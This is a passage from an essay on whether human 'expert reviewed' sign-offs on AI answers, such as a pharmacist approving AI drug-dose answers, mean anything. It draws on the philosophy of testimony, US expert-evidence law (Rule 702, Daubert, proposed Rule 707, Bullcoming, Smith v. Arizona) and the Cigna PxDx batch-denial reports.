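Lackey has a case for this too, which Bird and Hills (2024) discuss at length in *Expert Assertion and Knowledge*. Matilda is an experienced oncologist. Her patient's scans arrive on her day off, and Nancy, a competent medical student, reviews them. Nancy has time to tell Matilda only that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer. Matilda tells the patient this without qualification, and the diagnosis is correct. Lackey accepts that Matilda may know the diagnosis but thinks she should not have asserted it flatly. As the patient's oncologist, she ought to be able to explain or justify it,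 at least partly.

Bird and Hills disagree with Lackey. They point out that doctors and scientists constantly make assertions based on other people's work. A haematologist tells a patient that he is anaemic because the laboratory reported it, and in straightforward cases the laboratory doesn't send her the data. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, briefed the public on COVID-19 using mostly other people's analyses, and none of his many critics objected to that. Bird and Hills also construct a conversation in which Lackey's rule lets Matilda tell her patient "I know you have cancer" but not "you have cancer".

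Bird and Hills do offer an explanation of why some of these cases feel wrong, and it bears closely on sign-offs. In another of Lackey's examples, a congressional committee calls a NASA manager to testify about the cause of the Challenger disaster. He has neglected his duties and just repeats what a co-worker told him that morning. Bird and Hills accept that the committee may feel cheated, because, they think, it invited him to use his expertise on that very question. They contrast him with a colleague whom the chairman calls up from the audience at the last minute because the intended witness is ill. The colleague too can only repeat what someone else found, but the committee had no reason to expect more of him.

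A pharmacist who approves answers without reading them is in the same position as the manager. The hospital employs her to apply her expertise to each answer, and the doctor takes her signature to mean that she did. So even philosophers who accept second-hand expert statements don't excuse her. She could honestly write "the system is usually right about this", which is second-hand knowledge of the kind that Bird and Hills defend, but the hospital doesn't need a pharmacist's expertise to put that statement on 400 answers a day.

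Bird and Hills add that the committee knows from the manager's credentials that he is reliable when he uses his technical knowledge, but the credentials are no evidence that he is a good judge of which co-workers to believe. Similarly, a pharmacist's licence is evidence that she can judge doses, but not that she can judge when to trust an AI system, which is the only skill she used here.

The doctor may have no way to find any of this out. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg describes a woman, Wilma, whose friend Fred has always been reliable. One day Fred makes up a story about where Barney is, and by luck the story is true. Wilma has the same evidence as on any other day and has made no mistake, but she doesn't seem to *know* where Barney is. A doctor is in the same situation if a normally careful pharmacist approves one answer without checking it and the dose happens to be right. He can't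 fix this by being more careful himself, so someone has to make sure that the review took place.

### Whose statement an approved answer is

So far the pharmacist has been the speaker, but the AI system wrote the answer, and it is not obvious that a machine can testify. *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (Freiman and Miller, 2020) reports that the standard view among philosophers is that only humans can. It discusses an intermediate notion, quasi-testimony, which lets machines assert things under some conditions without treating them as people. One difference it lists between humans and computers is out of date: computers in 2020 could not easily switch contexts or say anything relevant in situations they weren't programmed for, but chatbots now routinely do both. *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman, 2024) responds to chatbots with a separate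 category. An output counts as "AI-testimony" if it has propositional content, if no other human is directly involved in generating and delivering it, and if people experience it as similar to a human's. By the second condition, an answer that reaches the doctor through the pharmacist is presumably no longer pure AI-testimony.

Sparrow and Flenady (2025) take a stricter view in *The Testimony Gap*, concluding that machines cannot assert anything and that their outputs, by themselves, provide no reason for belief or action. They follow the philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom asserting something means committing yourself to defend it with reasons and to act accordingly. Nobody, they argue, can hold a machine responsible for failing to do so.

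That conclusion still allows AI outputs to serve as evidence. Brandom imagines a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" at red things. The parrot isn't describing anything, but a listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby. Sparrow and Flenady accept this, and think AI outputs are like the squawks. A doctor can therefore treat an AI answer like a thermometer reading. If nine in ten of the system's answers are sound, an unreviewed answer is already fairly good evidence about the dose, though no one is accountable for it.

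On their account, a person who vouches for an output supplies this. The output becomes her commitment, and if someone disputes it, "the machine said so" is only an excuse. They worry that it may be unjust to hold people to claims they could not verify, and a pharmacist who has to sign without seeing the patient's record is in that position. They allow that a person may vouch for a machine because she has watched it perform well over time, as long as her peers consider her judgement sound. But a manager or a regulator can do that without reading any particular answer, so it is a different service from the pharmacist's review of individual answers.

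Whether the pharmacist asserts the answer by signing it, or only reports on it, depends on what she claims. "I read it" and "each statement matches its source" are reports about a text, and they remain true even if the guideline is wrong. But if she claims that "the answer is correct", she asserts the dose itself, just as if she had written the answer. Bird and Hills assume, plausibly, that anyone entitled to assert something may also assert what she knows to follow from it. So if the pharmacist may say that the answer is correct, and she knows that the answer is 350 mg every 48 hours, she may also say that the dose is 350 mg every 48 hours.

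Someone who reads "expert reviewed" cannot tell which of these it means. A company could easily let readers take the phrase as the expert's own assertion, then say after an accident that it was only a report about the text.

### What a layperson can find out about an expert

Goldman asks how a novice could choose between two experts who contradict each other. A default right to believe people doesn't help, because the novice can't believe both. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use. Most of them are also useful for judging a single expert, so the woman on the health website might look to them for reasons to trust the reviewer.

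| Kind of evidence | Why it is hard for a layperson to use | What "expert reviewed" supplies |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | Many of the premises are beyond her, and a polished speaker can seem better informed than he is | Nothing, unless the reviewer's reasons come with it |
| Agreement from other experts | They may simply be following one another | At most, that one person agreed with the AI answer |
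| Appraisals by other experts, including credentials | She has to trust whoever awarded them | A profession, and sometimes a name |
| Interests and biases | A whole field may share the same bias | Nothing |
| Track record | She has to be able to tell who turned out to be right | Nothing |

The label therefore gives a listener a little of one kind of reason to believe the output, and only appears to give another. A reviewer's agreement adds less if she would also have agreed with a wrong answer, which depends on how independent she is.

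Arguments can help even a listener who can't follow them. Goldman suggests that such a listener may reasonably infer that one expert knows more than her opponent if she rebuts every point he makes and he never rebuts hers. A reviewer who publishes her reasons, rather than only a label, at least gives other pharmacists an argument to rebut.

Evidence about an expert's interests is often the easiest to get, and it can matter a great deal. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. Among these studies, 38% of those sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A website that pays its reviewers for each approved answer, or drops the ones who reject too many, gives them a similar interest in approving answers. A label that didn't mention this would omit evidence that any reader could understand.

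Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of all. He argues that a novice can check some past answers without being an expert, because some questions become easy later. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether Santa Fe would have a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but on the day itself anyone there can look up and see. People who keep getting such things right must have some special way of knowing them, even if outsiders have no idea what it is.

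Errors in drug doses are harder to notice than errors in eclipse predictions. People usually notice a tenfold overdose. But if a dose is 20% too low, the patient may recover anyway, or may die of an infection that would have killed him at any dose, and no one suspects the pharmacist in either case. Her track record, like her miss rate, therefore has to come from a deliberate test.

### When the model is more reliable than its reviewer

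All of this assumes that the expert is more reliable than the machine, which is no longer a safe assumption. On Suvrat Raju's physics problems, for example, the model made fewer mistakes than the physicists who had contributed the problems.

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) asks what a person should do with the output of a system that is more reliable than she is. One answer, which Lange calls AI preemptionism, is that the output should *replace* her own reasons for and against the conclusion. It adapts the philosopher Linda Zagzebski's view of human authorities. The argument is that if the system has a better track record than she does, any weight she gives her own opinion will tend to lead her away from the right answer.

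Suppose, for example, that in 100 questions the system gets 2 wrong, the pharmacist working alone would get 5 wrong, and they never get the same question wrong. They disagree 7 times, and the system is right in 5 of those cases. If she substitutes her own answer whenever they disagree, patients get 5 wrong doses instead of 2. If she always defers to the system, they still get 2, and the hospital is paying for a review that prevents no errors.

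Lange rejects preemptionism for three reasons. A very good system's output may not take into account something the user knows, and the system's success makes people assume that it does. People who get all their information through such systems may find it hard to notice when the systems mislead them. A doctor who drops his own reasoning in favour of an output that comes without reasons has no grounds of his own. The third reason is weaker against models that print their reasoning, although the printed reasoning may not be what produced the answer.

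Lange says the user should instead *add* the output to her reasons, usually with heavy weight. She should withhold or reconsider her deference if the question is outside the range the system has been validated for, if there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees, or if she has a reason of her own that the system plausibly did not consider. Otherwise she should defer.

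The word "otherwise" brings this closer to preemptionism than Lange suggests. The two users would usually do the same thing, but Lange's user has to keep using her own knowledge to recognise the exceptions. This gives a reason for human oversight that is unrelated to having someone to blame. Lange also hopes that it will keep experts from losing their skills, which seems optimistic if the exceptions turn up only twice in a hundred answers.

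The four situations change what the pharmacist should do. Her disagreement alone is not a good reason to change the system's answer, because she isn't comparably reliable. But suppose one of the system's two mistakes occurred because it never received information about an allergy the patient mentioned this morning. If she corrects that answer and leaves the other 99 alone, the number of wrong doses falls from 2 to 1, which neither she nor the system could have achieved alone. She should spend more time on what the system might not have known and less on redoing its arithmetic. Her sign-off would also be more informative if it recorded that she had looked for such missing information, not only that she agreed.

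The doctor faces the same choice about the pharmacist's approval. Lackey objects to preemption even for human authorities, since it could require a man to believe his otherwise reliable pastor when the pastor tells him that women are inferior. If the doctor saw a rash on the patient's arm an hour ago, he shouldn't let the pharmacist's signature replace what he saw, because she may have approved the dose before anyone wrote the rash down.

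## Checking that the reviewer can judge this kind of answer

The doctor can't tell whether the pharmacist is good at finding mistakes in an AI system's answers about antibiotics. The hospital is better placed to find out, and it should do so before it gives her answers to review.

American judges face a similar problem when one side in a lawsuit calls an expert witness. Jurors often can't tell a sound method from one that is merely impressive, so the judge examines the method first and decides whether the jury will hear the expert. Lawyers call this gatekeeping. Over about thirty years, judges have developed a set of questions for doing this, and most of them work just as well for a pharmacist.

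### What Rule 702 requires

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 sets the conditions for expert testimony in US federal courts. A witness can qualify through knowledge, skill, experience, training or education, so a mechanic with no degree may testify about brakes. The side that calls the expert (the proponent) must also show the judge four things.

| What the proponent must show | What it would mean for the pharmacist |
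|---|---|
| The expert's specialised knowledge will help the judge or jury | The doctor can multiply 5 by 70 himself, but he needs her to say how failing kidneys change the dosing interval |
| The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data | She has the patient's weight, kidney results, allergies and other drugs, and not only the AI answer |
| The testimony comes from reliable principles and methods | Her way of checking answers does find dosing errors, including omissions |
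| The opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case | She carried out the whole check on this answer, and her approval claims no more than the check supports |

The pharmacist's licence shows that she qualifies. It is also some evidence that she knows sound methods, since she had to learn them to get it. But it does not show whether she had the patient's record open on Tuesday afternoon or skipped half the check.

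One of two changes made to the rule's wording in December 2023 requires the proponent to show that it is "more likely than not" that the testimony meets all four requirements. The Supreme Court had already applied this standard to preliminary questions of this kind since 1987. But many courts had been treating the requirements as questions of weight, letting the expert testify and leaving jurors to decide how much a thin basis or a badly applied method mattered, as Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the federal courts' advisory committee on evidence, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). In its note to the amendment, the committee calls this an incorrect application of the rule (quoted in HCBA Lawyer, *Amendments to Federal Rule of Evidence 702 Take Effect in December 2023*, 2023).

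The other change is to the fourth requirement, which used to be that the expert "has reliably applied" the methods and is now that the expert's *opinion* reflects a reliable application. The new wording makes it harder for an expert who has done careful work to claim more than the work supports. According to a law firm's summary, Carlton Fields' *Federal Rule Amendment Clarifies Requirements for Admitting Expert Testimony*, the note instructs judges to keep opinions within what the basis and method can support. Forensic evidence was a large part of the reason for the change. Capra (2024), the law professor who drafts the committee's proposals, recalls someone asking whether the committee could "change a comma" in Rule 702 as an excuse to write a long note on forensic testimony. He said no, but a critical report from the president's council of science advisers had convinced him that the rule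 needed a real amendment.

Under the "more likely than not" standard, the judge has to find that the expert's method is probably reliable, not that the expert's answer is probably right. Nine in ten of the AI system's answers are sound before anyone reviews them. If a hospital required only that each answer its pharmacist approves is more likely than not to be right, she could meet that target by approving every answer unread.

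The standard is rather low for a hospital's purposes, even when the hospital reads it correctly. A judge decides about one witness in one case, and wrongly excluding a good expert may make a party lose the lawsuit, so it makes some sense to treat that mistake as about as bad as admitting a bad expert. A hospital takes a much larger risk if it is 51% sure its pharmacist's method works and then lets her approve 400 answers a shift. It can also get better evidence than a judge can, by testing her before she starts.

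### What makes a method reliable

Before *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a suit over birth defects that two families blamed on a morning sickness drug, many courts asked only whether an expert's method was generally accepted in its field. In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court told judges to make their own preliminary assessment of whether the expert's reasoning is scientifically valid and can properly be applied to the facts, according to the official summary reproduced in Komorn Law's *Federal Rules of Evidence, Rule 702* (2020). The Court suggested five things to consider: whether the method can be tested and has been, its known or potential error rate, peer review, the standards that control its use, and general acceptance.

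Testing the pharmacist's checking would mean giving her answers that include known errors and seeing which ones she rejects, which would also provide her error rate. Peer review would mean that other pharmacists had examined her checking procedure, not just that they think well of her. Standards would mean a written procedure that lists which sources to open and when to call a colleague. Without one, she may check answers differently in the morning than in the afternoon.

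General acceptance is the weakest of the five here. The profession has long accepted that pharmacists should check doctors' prescriptions, but reviewing an AI system's answers is a newer job. If every hospital adopted this kind of review, that would mainly show that hospitals found it convenient.

The reviewer's licence gives the hospital little evidence that she can judge this kind of answer. Her examiners tested whether she could work out doses and spot the sort of mistake a tired doctor makes, such as a misplaced decimal point. They didn't measure what share of an AI system's errors she catches, and the system may make different ones, such as fluently and confidently citing a guideline that doesn't exist. She may still be very good at catching those.

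*General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) concerned the gap between an expert's evidence and his conclusion. Robert Joiner, an electrician with lung cancer, had worked with equipment contaminated by chemicals called PCBs. His experts relied partly on a study in which infant mice developed cancer after researchers injected them with massive doses of PCBs. The Court held that a judge need not admit an opinion that only the expert's *ipse dixit*, or say-so, connects to the data. Joiner's experts were qualified and the mouse data were real, but the experts had not explained how those data supported their conclusion about his cancer.

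A pharmacist leaves the same gap if she attaches the patient's kidney results to an approval and writes "dose appropriate in my professional judgement". She could close it by adding one line to record that this morning's result falls in the range for which the guideline gives a 48-hour interval. The hospital leaves a similar gap when it concludes that she catches the AI system's mistakes because she is a licensed pharmacist. Her licence is the data, and the hospital has only asserted that it supports the conclusion.

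After *Daubert*, some lawyers argued that these tests applied only to scientists, not to people who testify from experience. The Court rejected this in *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999). A minivan's tyre had blown out, killing a passenger, and the family's expert blamed a defect after looking at the tyre and feeling it. Nobody seriously doubted his qualifications, which included ten years at Michelin. Without faulting visual inspection in general, the Court asked whether his particular method could show why this tyre had failed. The tyre was old, bald in places and badly repaired, and he had explained away several signs of misuse.

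*Kumho Tire* is probably the most useful of these cases for someone who has to choose a reviewer. The hospital needs to know whether this pharmacist can find the errors in this kind of answer, with the records and the 72 seconds it gives her, rather than whether pharmacists in general can judge doses. Her licence covers both antibiotics for adults and chemotherapy for children, but she might be excellent on the first and poor on the second.

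Experience can still count. Under the committee's note of 2000, which Furman quotes, a witness who relies on experience should explain how it leads to the conclusion, why it is a sufficient basis, and how the witness applied it to the facts. For reviewers of AI answers, the hardest of these is explaining why their experience is sufficient. Suppose the pharmacist has reviewed 10,000 answers. If nobody told her which of her approvals were wrong, she has had few chances to learn from her mistakes.

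### When the expert leans on an AI tool

An expert who uses AI to reach her opinion has to show that the AI is reliable too. Briefing papers for the May meeting of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) describe two cases in which experts failed to show this.

In *Jackson v. Nuvasive*, a damages expert in a federal court in Delaware used two software tools to value eight patents. He could not explain how one calculated its "Combined Patent Impact" score. He understood the other, an AI-powered tool called IPLytics, but he gave all its inputs, including the number of inventors, equal weight without any reason to think they bore on a patent's value. The judge excluded his testimony. Understanding how IPLytics worked was not enough, because he couldn't explain why its output showed what the patents were worth.

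In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a trust dispute in a New York state court, an expert had used Microsoft Copilot to cross-check his damages calculation, but he couldn't remember what he had typed in or say which sources Copilot had used. The court gave Copilot one prompt repeatedly and got a different figure each time. The court found no evidence that Copilot was reliable, in general or in this case.

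A pharmacist with 72 seconds may want to paste the AI system's answer into a second chatbot and ask whether it is right. This might be a good way to find errors, since current models are much better at arithmetic than Copilot was in 2024. But her approval could rest on this check only if she kept the prompt and the reply, and the hospital had some evidence that the second chatbot catches wrong doses. The expert in *Weber* had no record of what he had asked, and a better chatbot would not have solved that problem.

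### Admissible does not mean true

A judge who admits an expert's opinion has found its basis reliable enough for the jury to hear, but has not decided that the opinion is true. In many trials the judge admits opposing experts who contradict each other, so at least one of them must be wrong. The jurors then decide whom to believe, and judges instruct them not to accept testimony merely because the witness is an expert. Excluding an opinion doesn't establish that it is false either. In Mr Joiner's case, the Supreme Court did not decide whether PCBs had contributed to his cancer.

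The hospital makes a similar decision when it admits the pharmacist as a reviewer of antibiotic answers. She could satisfy every test in *Daubert* and still have a miss rate of 20%, so that 20 of her 875 approved answers would be wrong. A judge considers the error rate, among other things, but neither Rule 702 nor *Daubert* sets a maximum.

Companies can easily blur the difference between admitting an expert's testimony and believing it. "All our reviewers are licensed pharmacists with ten years' experience" is at best a reason to consider the reviewers' opinions. It doesn't establish that the answer on a reader's screen is correct, just as a court's decision to admit testimony doesn't settle whether the jury should believe it.

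### The proposed rule for AI evidence without an expert

Rule 702 clearly applies when a testifying expert relies on AI. The law is much less clear when AI output comes into court without an expert. Solum (2026), in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, quotes law professor Jeffrey Bellin's example that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator.

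The advisory committee drafted a new Rule 707 to close this gap. The draft it published in August 2025 covered "machine-generated" evidence that a party offers without an expert, if the same content would count as expert testimony from a person. The party would have to show that the output met the four requirements of Rule 702. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments.

In the briefing papers, Capra argues for borrowing Rule 702's requirements because courts already demand proof that the AI is reliable when an expert relies on it, and should demand the same proof when a party offers the output alone. Otherwise a party could avoid hard questions about its software by not calling an expert.

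The public was not enthusiastic. Furman's report includes minutes that count 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline, of which 3 supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The objections came from several directions:

- Many people found "machine-generated" too broad, since it might cover emails and faxes, and thought the exception for simple instruments vague.
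- The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026).
- Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a conservative legal group, liked the aim but argued that the text would encourage unreliable evidence. Others similarly feared that it would show parties how to get AI evidence in without an expert.
- The Department of Justice said it would rather have no Rule 707 at all. It thought the problem had yet to appear in court and that judges could already demand an expert where they needed one.

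The Berkeley law professor Andrea Roth had a good reply to the fear of a new route around experts. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that she wrote, "the status quo already allows this." Federal public defenders also said they were already seeing such evidence. One of them, Nicole Owens, distinguished software that copies a phone's contents from an AI tool that infers relationships from them. She thought the copy might need no expert, but that the inference was work an expert would normally do. In a hospital, copying is like fetching a patient's weight from the record, and inferring is like recommending a dose.

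In May 2026 the committee rewrote the rule to cover "artificial intelligence" instead of machines in general, require advance notice to the other side, and drop the exception for simple instruments. The redraft's main addition is that the party must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances the judge may accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests and objective studies that show a low error rate.

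The committee had considered requiring an expert, both to establish reliability and to be questioned at trial. Some commenters wanted this, while others thought good tests could be enough. The second view has some merit for large AI models. Nobody can explain step by step how such a model arrived at 350 mg, so an expert's account of its workings may be less useful than a record of how often it gets doses right. The draft note partly reflects this view. Under it, judges should exclude the output of an inexplicable process in most cases, but a party can overcome the problem by presenting both an expert who describes how the machine was trained and studies showing that it rarely errs. An expert can also help by judging whether the tests resemble the case at hand, since a low error rate on healthy adults wouldn't show that the model gets doses right for a patient with failing kidneys.

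Under the redraft, the pharmacist would often be the wrong expert. She can say whether 350 mg is the right dose, but not whether the system produced it reliably. If she worked out the dose herself, she could give her own opinion under Rule 702 and leave out the AI answer. But if she approved the answer partly because the system is usually right about antibiotics, someone has to show that the system is usually right, and her pharmacy degree did not prepare her to do that. The hospital would need a second person who knows how the system was tested, on which patients, and what changed in the last update.

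As of early December 2026, no version of Rule 707 is in force. In May, the committee decided to take the redraft to AI specialists and trial lawyers in the autumn instead of publishing it again. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, a submission from LCJ, which lobbies on court rules, describes the October symposium as a chance to ask whether the rule is necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years, so the rule would not be in force soon even if officials revived it.

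### What a court has that a hospital lacks

In a trial, the opposing party has a strong interest in finding whatever is wrong with the expert. Its lawyers read her report, question her in front of the jury and hire an expert of their own. The Supreme Court relied on this in *Daubert*, where it named cross-examination and contrary evidence among the proper ways to attack "shaky but admissible" testimony. Judges can admit some doubtful opinions because the other side will challenge them.

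Nobody checks the dose after the pharmacist. The doctor is busy, the patient doesn't know what to ask, and the next person to handle the dose may be the nurse who injects it. Someone who reads a "doctor reviewed" label on a website can't question the doctor. The committee had the same worry about AI output, which lawyers can't cross-examine, and its draft note suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume the output is reliable just because a machine produced it. A label that says only "doctor reviewed" deserves a similar warning, even though it refers to a human reviewer.

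This weakens the comparison with courts. An organisation that asks the same questions as a judge but has no opposing party should probably demand better answers than a judge would.

A judge has no stake in whether an expert testifies, but the managers who decide whether the pharmacist is competent also want the queue cleared. An AI company that selects and approves its own reviewers acts as both the proponent and the judge. Even disinterested judges applied Rule 702 too loosely for years, which is why the committee amended it.

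A hospital could provide some of the scrutiny of cross-examination by asking a second pharmacist to argue against a sample of the reviewer's approvals. He would have the patient's record and could ask her how she ruled out a drug interaction. A colleague would probably press less hard than a hostile lawyer, but he would soon find a reviewer who couldn't explain her approvals.

The hospital has one advantage over the court because it sees the same pharmacist review thousands of similar answers and can slip in some whose errors it already knows. A judge usually sees an expert on one case and may never learn whether the opinion was right.

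### Routine work and the cost of asking

An obvious objection is that these checks are far too demanding for everyday use. A dispute over an expert in court can involve written reports, hours of questioning and a hearing, while many of the pharmacist's 400 answers are about things like whether to keep ear drops in the fridge. If the hospital can't let her start until it has an error rate for every kind of question, doctors will probably use the AI system without any review in the meantime, which would leave patients worse off. A commercial trial lawyer also raised proportionality in a personal comment on Rule 707, hosted on the law firm Becker's website (2026), as one of the things a new rule should preserve.

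The complaint is right about the hearing but wrong about the questions. Most of them concern the reviewer's method, so the hospital can answer them once for each reviewer and each kind of question she reviews, and again when the system changes substantially. Only the facts she had and the check she carried out need attention in every review, and a record that she opened the chart and followed the procedure may be enough for those.

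Courts also adjust their questions to the case. In *Kumho Tire*, the Supreme Court said that the *Daubert* factors are flexible and that judges may choose which ones suit the case. The redraft of Rule 707 would exempt facts that a court can accept without proof. The committee's example was distances from Google Maps, where nobody needs an expert to explain how Google reliably measured them.

A licence and a current reference book are enough for the ear drops. For antibiotics in patients with failing kidneys, the hospital should want a written procedure and a test that includes known errors. For chemotherapy, it might accept only specialist cancer pharmacists, test them more often, and give them much more than 72 seconds.

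Sorting questions this way is hard because a dangerous question can look routine. For example, a nurse may ask whether she can crush a tablet for a patient who has trouble swallowing. This is harmless with most tablets, but crushing a slow-release one can deliver a whole day's dose at once. The hospital should therefore set the level of scrutiny by the worst harm a wrong answer could cause, not by how easy the question looks.

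## Showing that the expert did the review

Suppose the hospital has tested its pharmacist and found that she catches most dosing errors when she follows the procedure. Its log shows that she approved the antibiotic answer on Tuesday at 14:07. A manager can conclude from the log that someone with her login, probably the pharmacist herself, clicked "approve" at that time. He can't tell whether she opened the patient's record, or whether she could have stopped the dose if she had objected to it.

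With the entry, the hospital at least knows whom to ask after an accident. But the expert's test results measure how well she does when she carries out the check, so they are little evidence about Tuesday's answer unless there is also evidence that she did the check that day.

### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

The best-known example of experts signing decisions without much review comes from American health insurance. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on PxDx, a system at the insurer Cigna that compares the procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis and flags the claim if the pairing isn't on a list of accepted ones. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches. According to internal documents, they denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, taking an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

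The average time per claim limits how many claims the doctors could have reviewed properly, though it doesn't show how long they spent on any one claim. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of 300,000 denials, or 100 hours in total. If a proper review takes 72 seconds, the time the pharmacist has for each answer, they could have properly reviewed at most 5,000 claims, leaving no time for the other 295,000.

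Cigna called the reporting misleading. It said that PxDx is simple code-matching and not AI, that it covers common, inexpensive tests, and that nobody goes without care because the check happens after the treatment. The last point is fair, although the patient may still get a bill. The first point could be a reason to leave doctors out, since matching two codes against a list may not need a doctor, but then the insurer should not tell patients that a doctor decided.

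In *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, filed in federal court in California in 2023, patients argued among other things that their plans promised a decision by a medical director. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed. The judge considered only whether the complaint was legally sufficient, so the ruling did not establish what the doctors had read.

### What to record

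A good record lets someone who wasn't there work out what the reviewer examined. For the antibiotic answer, it might look like this:

| What to record | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Material available | The exact text of the answer, the doctor's question, and the patient's chart as it stood at 14:03 | Whether she looked at all of it |
| Points checked | Dose per kilogram, interval, allergies; drug interactions not checked | Whether she checked them well |
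| Sources opened | The guideline's page on kidney failure and this morning's blood results | Whether she read what she opened |
| Time spent | Four minutes | Whether she spent it on the dose |
| Changes made | Interval changed from 24 to 48 hours, with the reason | Whether she examined the parts she left alone |
| Power to reject | The ward could not get the drug until she approved it | Whether she felt free to refuse |

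Software should record as much of this as possible, because a pharmacist in a hurry can tick boxes for things she didn't do. But she herself has to enter which points she checked.

Records of this kind are better evidence that a review was missed than that it was done well. If the reviewer never opened the chart, she almost certainly didn't check this morning's kidney result, but if she did open it, she may have been looking at something else. And if managers start judging reviewers by how many minutes they keep a chart open, some reviewers will leave it open without reading it.

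A correction is better evidence, because it is hard to correct an interval without having read it. But nine in ten of the AI system's answers are sound, so most good reviews end with no change. A lack of changes suggests poor review only when it continues over many answers. A pharmacist who approves a thousand answers in a row without changing one has probably missed about a hundred errors.

If the pharmacist sees only some of the answers, the record should also show how the hospital chose them. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had an AI model sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers by topic, using eight versions of the instructions and settings. All eight versions were 68% to 70% accurate. But a rule that sent every answer with a confidence score below 0.99 to a person would have sent 0.9% of the answers under one version and 41% under another. An organisation could therefore truthfully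 report that a person reviewed every flagged answer, even if fewer than 1% of its answers were flagged.

Yorke also read 37 British and EU policy documents on the use of AI in public services. Both sets call for testing and oversight, but they don't consistently call for organisations to report how they choose outputs for review.

### An expert who passes on someone else's judgement

Even a complete record leaves open how much of the work the reviewer must do personally. American courts have had to answer this question for expert witnesses, who routinely rely on other people.

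In the 1990s an Indiana manufacturer wanted another company, CTS, to share the cost of cleaning up a city's polluted wells. Its case depended on where groundwater had flowed about twenty years earlier, which specialists reconstruct with mathematical models. The manufacturer's only expert witness, Nicholas Valkenburg, was a hydrogeologist, but he admitted that he was no expert in those models, which colleagues at his consulting firm had built. *Dura Automotive Systems of Indiana, Inc. v. CTS Corporation* (Posner, 2002), a federal appeals court opinion, upheld the trial judge's decision to bar his testimony, and the manufacturer lost.

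Under the ruling, experts may use assistants, and a doctor may base a diagnosis on an X-ray without being a radiologist. The problem arises when assistants exercise professional judgement that the expert can't assess and whose soundness is in dispute. A scientist may not be "the mouthpiece of a scientist in a different specialty". Valkenburg's colleagues had described their modelling as a repeated process of choosing and adjusting inputs. Posner remarked that a firm hired to help one side could be expected to use any freedom in such choices to favour that side. If the firm had only mapped the present flow of groundwater, the work might have been routine enough for Valkenburg to rely on.

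Judge Diane Wood dissented. She pointed out that Valkenburg had told the modellers to raise the assumed pumping rate from 5 to 6 million gallons a day and to divide the area into zones. He had left them mostly the choice of program. Her objection is serious for anyone who works with AI, because many experts now control a system's inputs without being able to judge what it does with them.

The case governs only what a jury may hear, but its distinction is useful outside court. The pharmacist can judge a dose, so she isn't a mouthpiece just because the AI system wrote the answer first. She would become one if the dose depended on a genetic prediction of how fast the patient's body clears the drug, and she approved that prediction without knowing how to assess it. To avoid that, she could ask someone who does know, or say only that the dose is right if the prediction is right.

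The rule is less help against laziness. Valkenburg's main problem was that he couldn't judge the modelling. A pharmacist who could have judged the dose but didn't bother would pass a test of ability, although a lawyer could still ask her in court what she had done.

### Witnesses who vouch for tests they did not perform

Two criminal cases are closer to her situation. The Confrontation Clause of the US Constitution gives a defendant the right to question the witnesses against him. In both cases, prosecutors called a qualified expert to testify about a test that the expert had not performed or watched.

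In *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011), laboratory analyst Curtis Caylor had certified that a driver's blood contained 0.21 grams of alcohol per hundred millilitres, above the 0.16 threshold for aggravated drunk driving. By the day of the trial, the laboratory had put Caylor on unpaid leave and would not say why. The prosecution instead called his colleague Gerasimos Razatos, who knew the machine and the procedures but had neither watched nor reviewed this test. New Mexico's highest court accepted this, reasoning that Caylor had only copied a number from a machine. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four, holding that the driver had a right to question Caylor himself.

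Besides the number, Caylor had certified that the sample arrived with its seal intact and that he had followed the laboratory's procedure. By leaving the "remarks" section empty, he had also represented that nothing had affected the result. These statements matter because, according to a manual the Court cited, people cause 93% of the errors in such tests, before or after the machine analyzes the sample. Razatos couldn't confirm any of Caylor's statements. He conceded at trial that you don't know whether someone followed the protocol unless you watch.

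If a blank section on a review form means "no problems", a pharmacist who never looked will hand in the same form as one who looked and found nothing. It is safer to make the pharmacist enter a finding for each point, so that a blank means she didn't check it.

Arizona prosecutors later tried a variation, which the U.S. Supreme Court considered in *Smith v. Arizona* (2024). An analyst, Elizabeth Rast, had tested suspected drugs and then left the laboratory. Prosecutors announced that a substitute, Greggory Longoni, would give "an independent opinion" on her testing, and that they expected him to reach the same conclusion. He read her notes, told the jury which tests she had run, and did reach the same conclusion. When the prosecutor asked whether she had run a blank to make sure the equipment was clean, he answered, "According to the notes, yes."

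The Court held that if an expert repeats an absent analyst's statements to support his opinion, and they support it only if they are true, the prosecution is offering them as true, even if he calls his opinion independent. If Rast had lied about her work, his opinion would have been worthless. The justices left one condition for the Arizona courts to decide, whether her notes were "testimonial", meaning roughly that she wrote them mainly for use in a prosecution.

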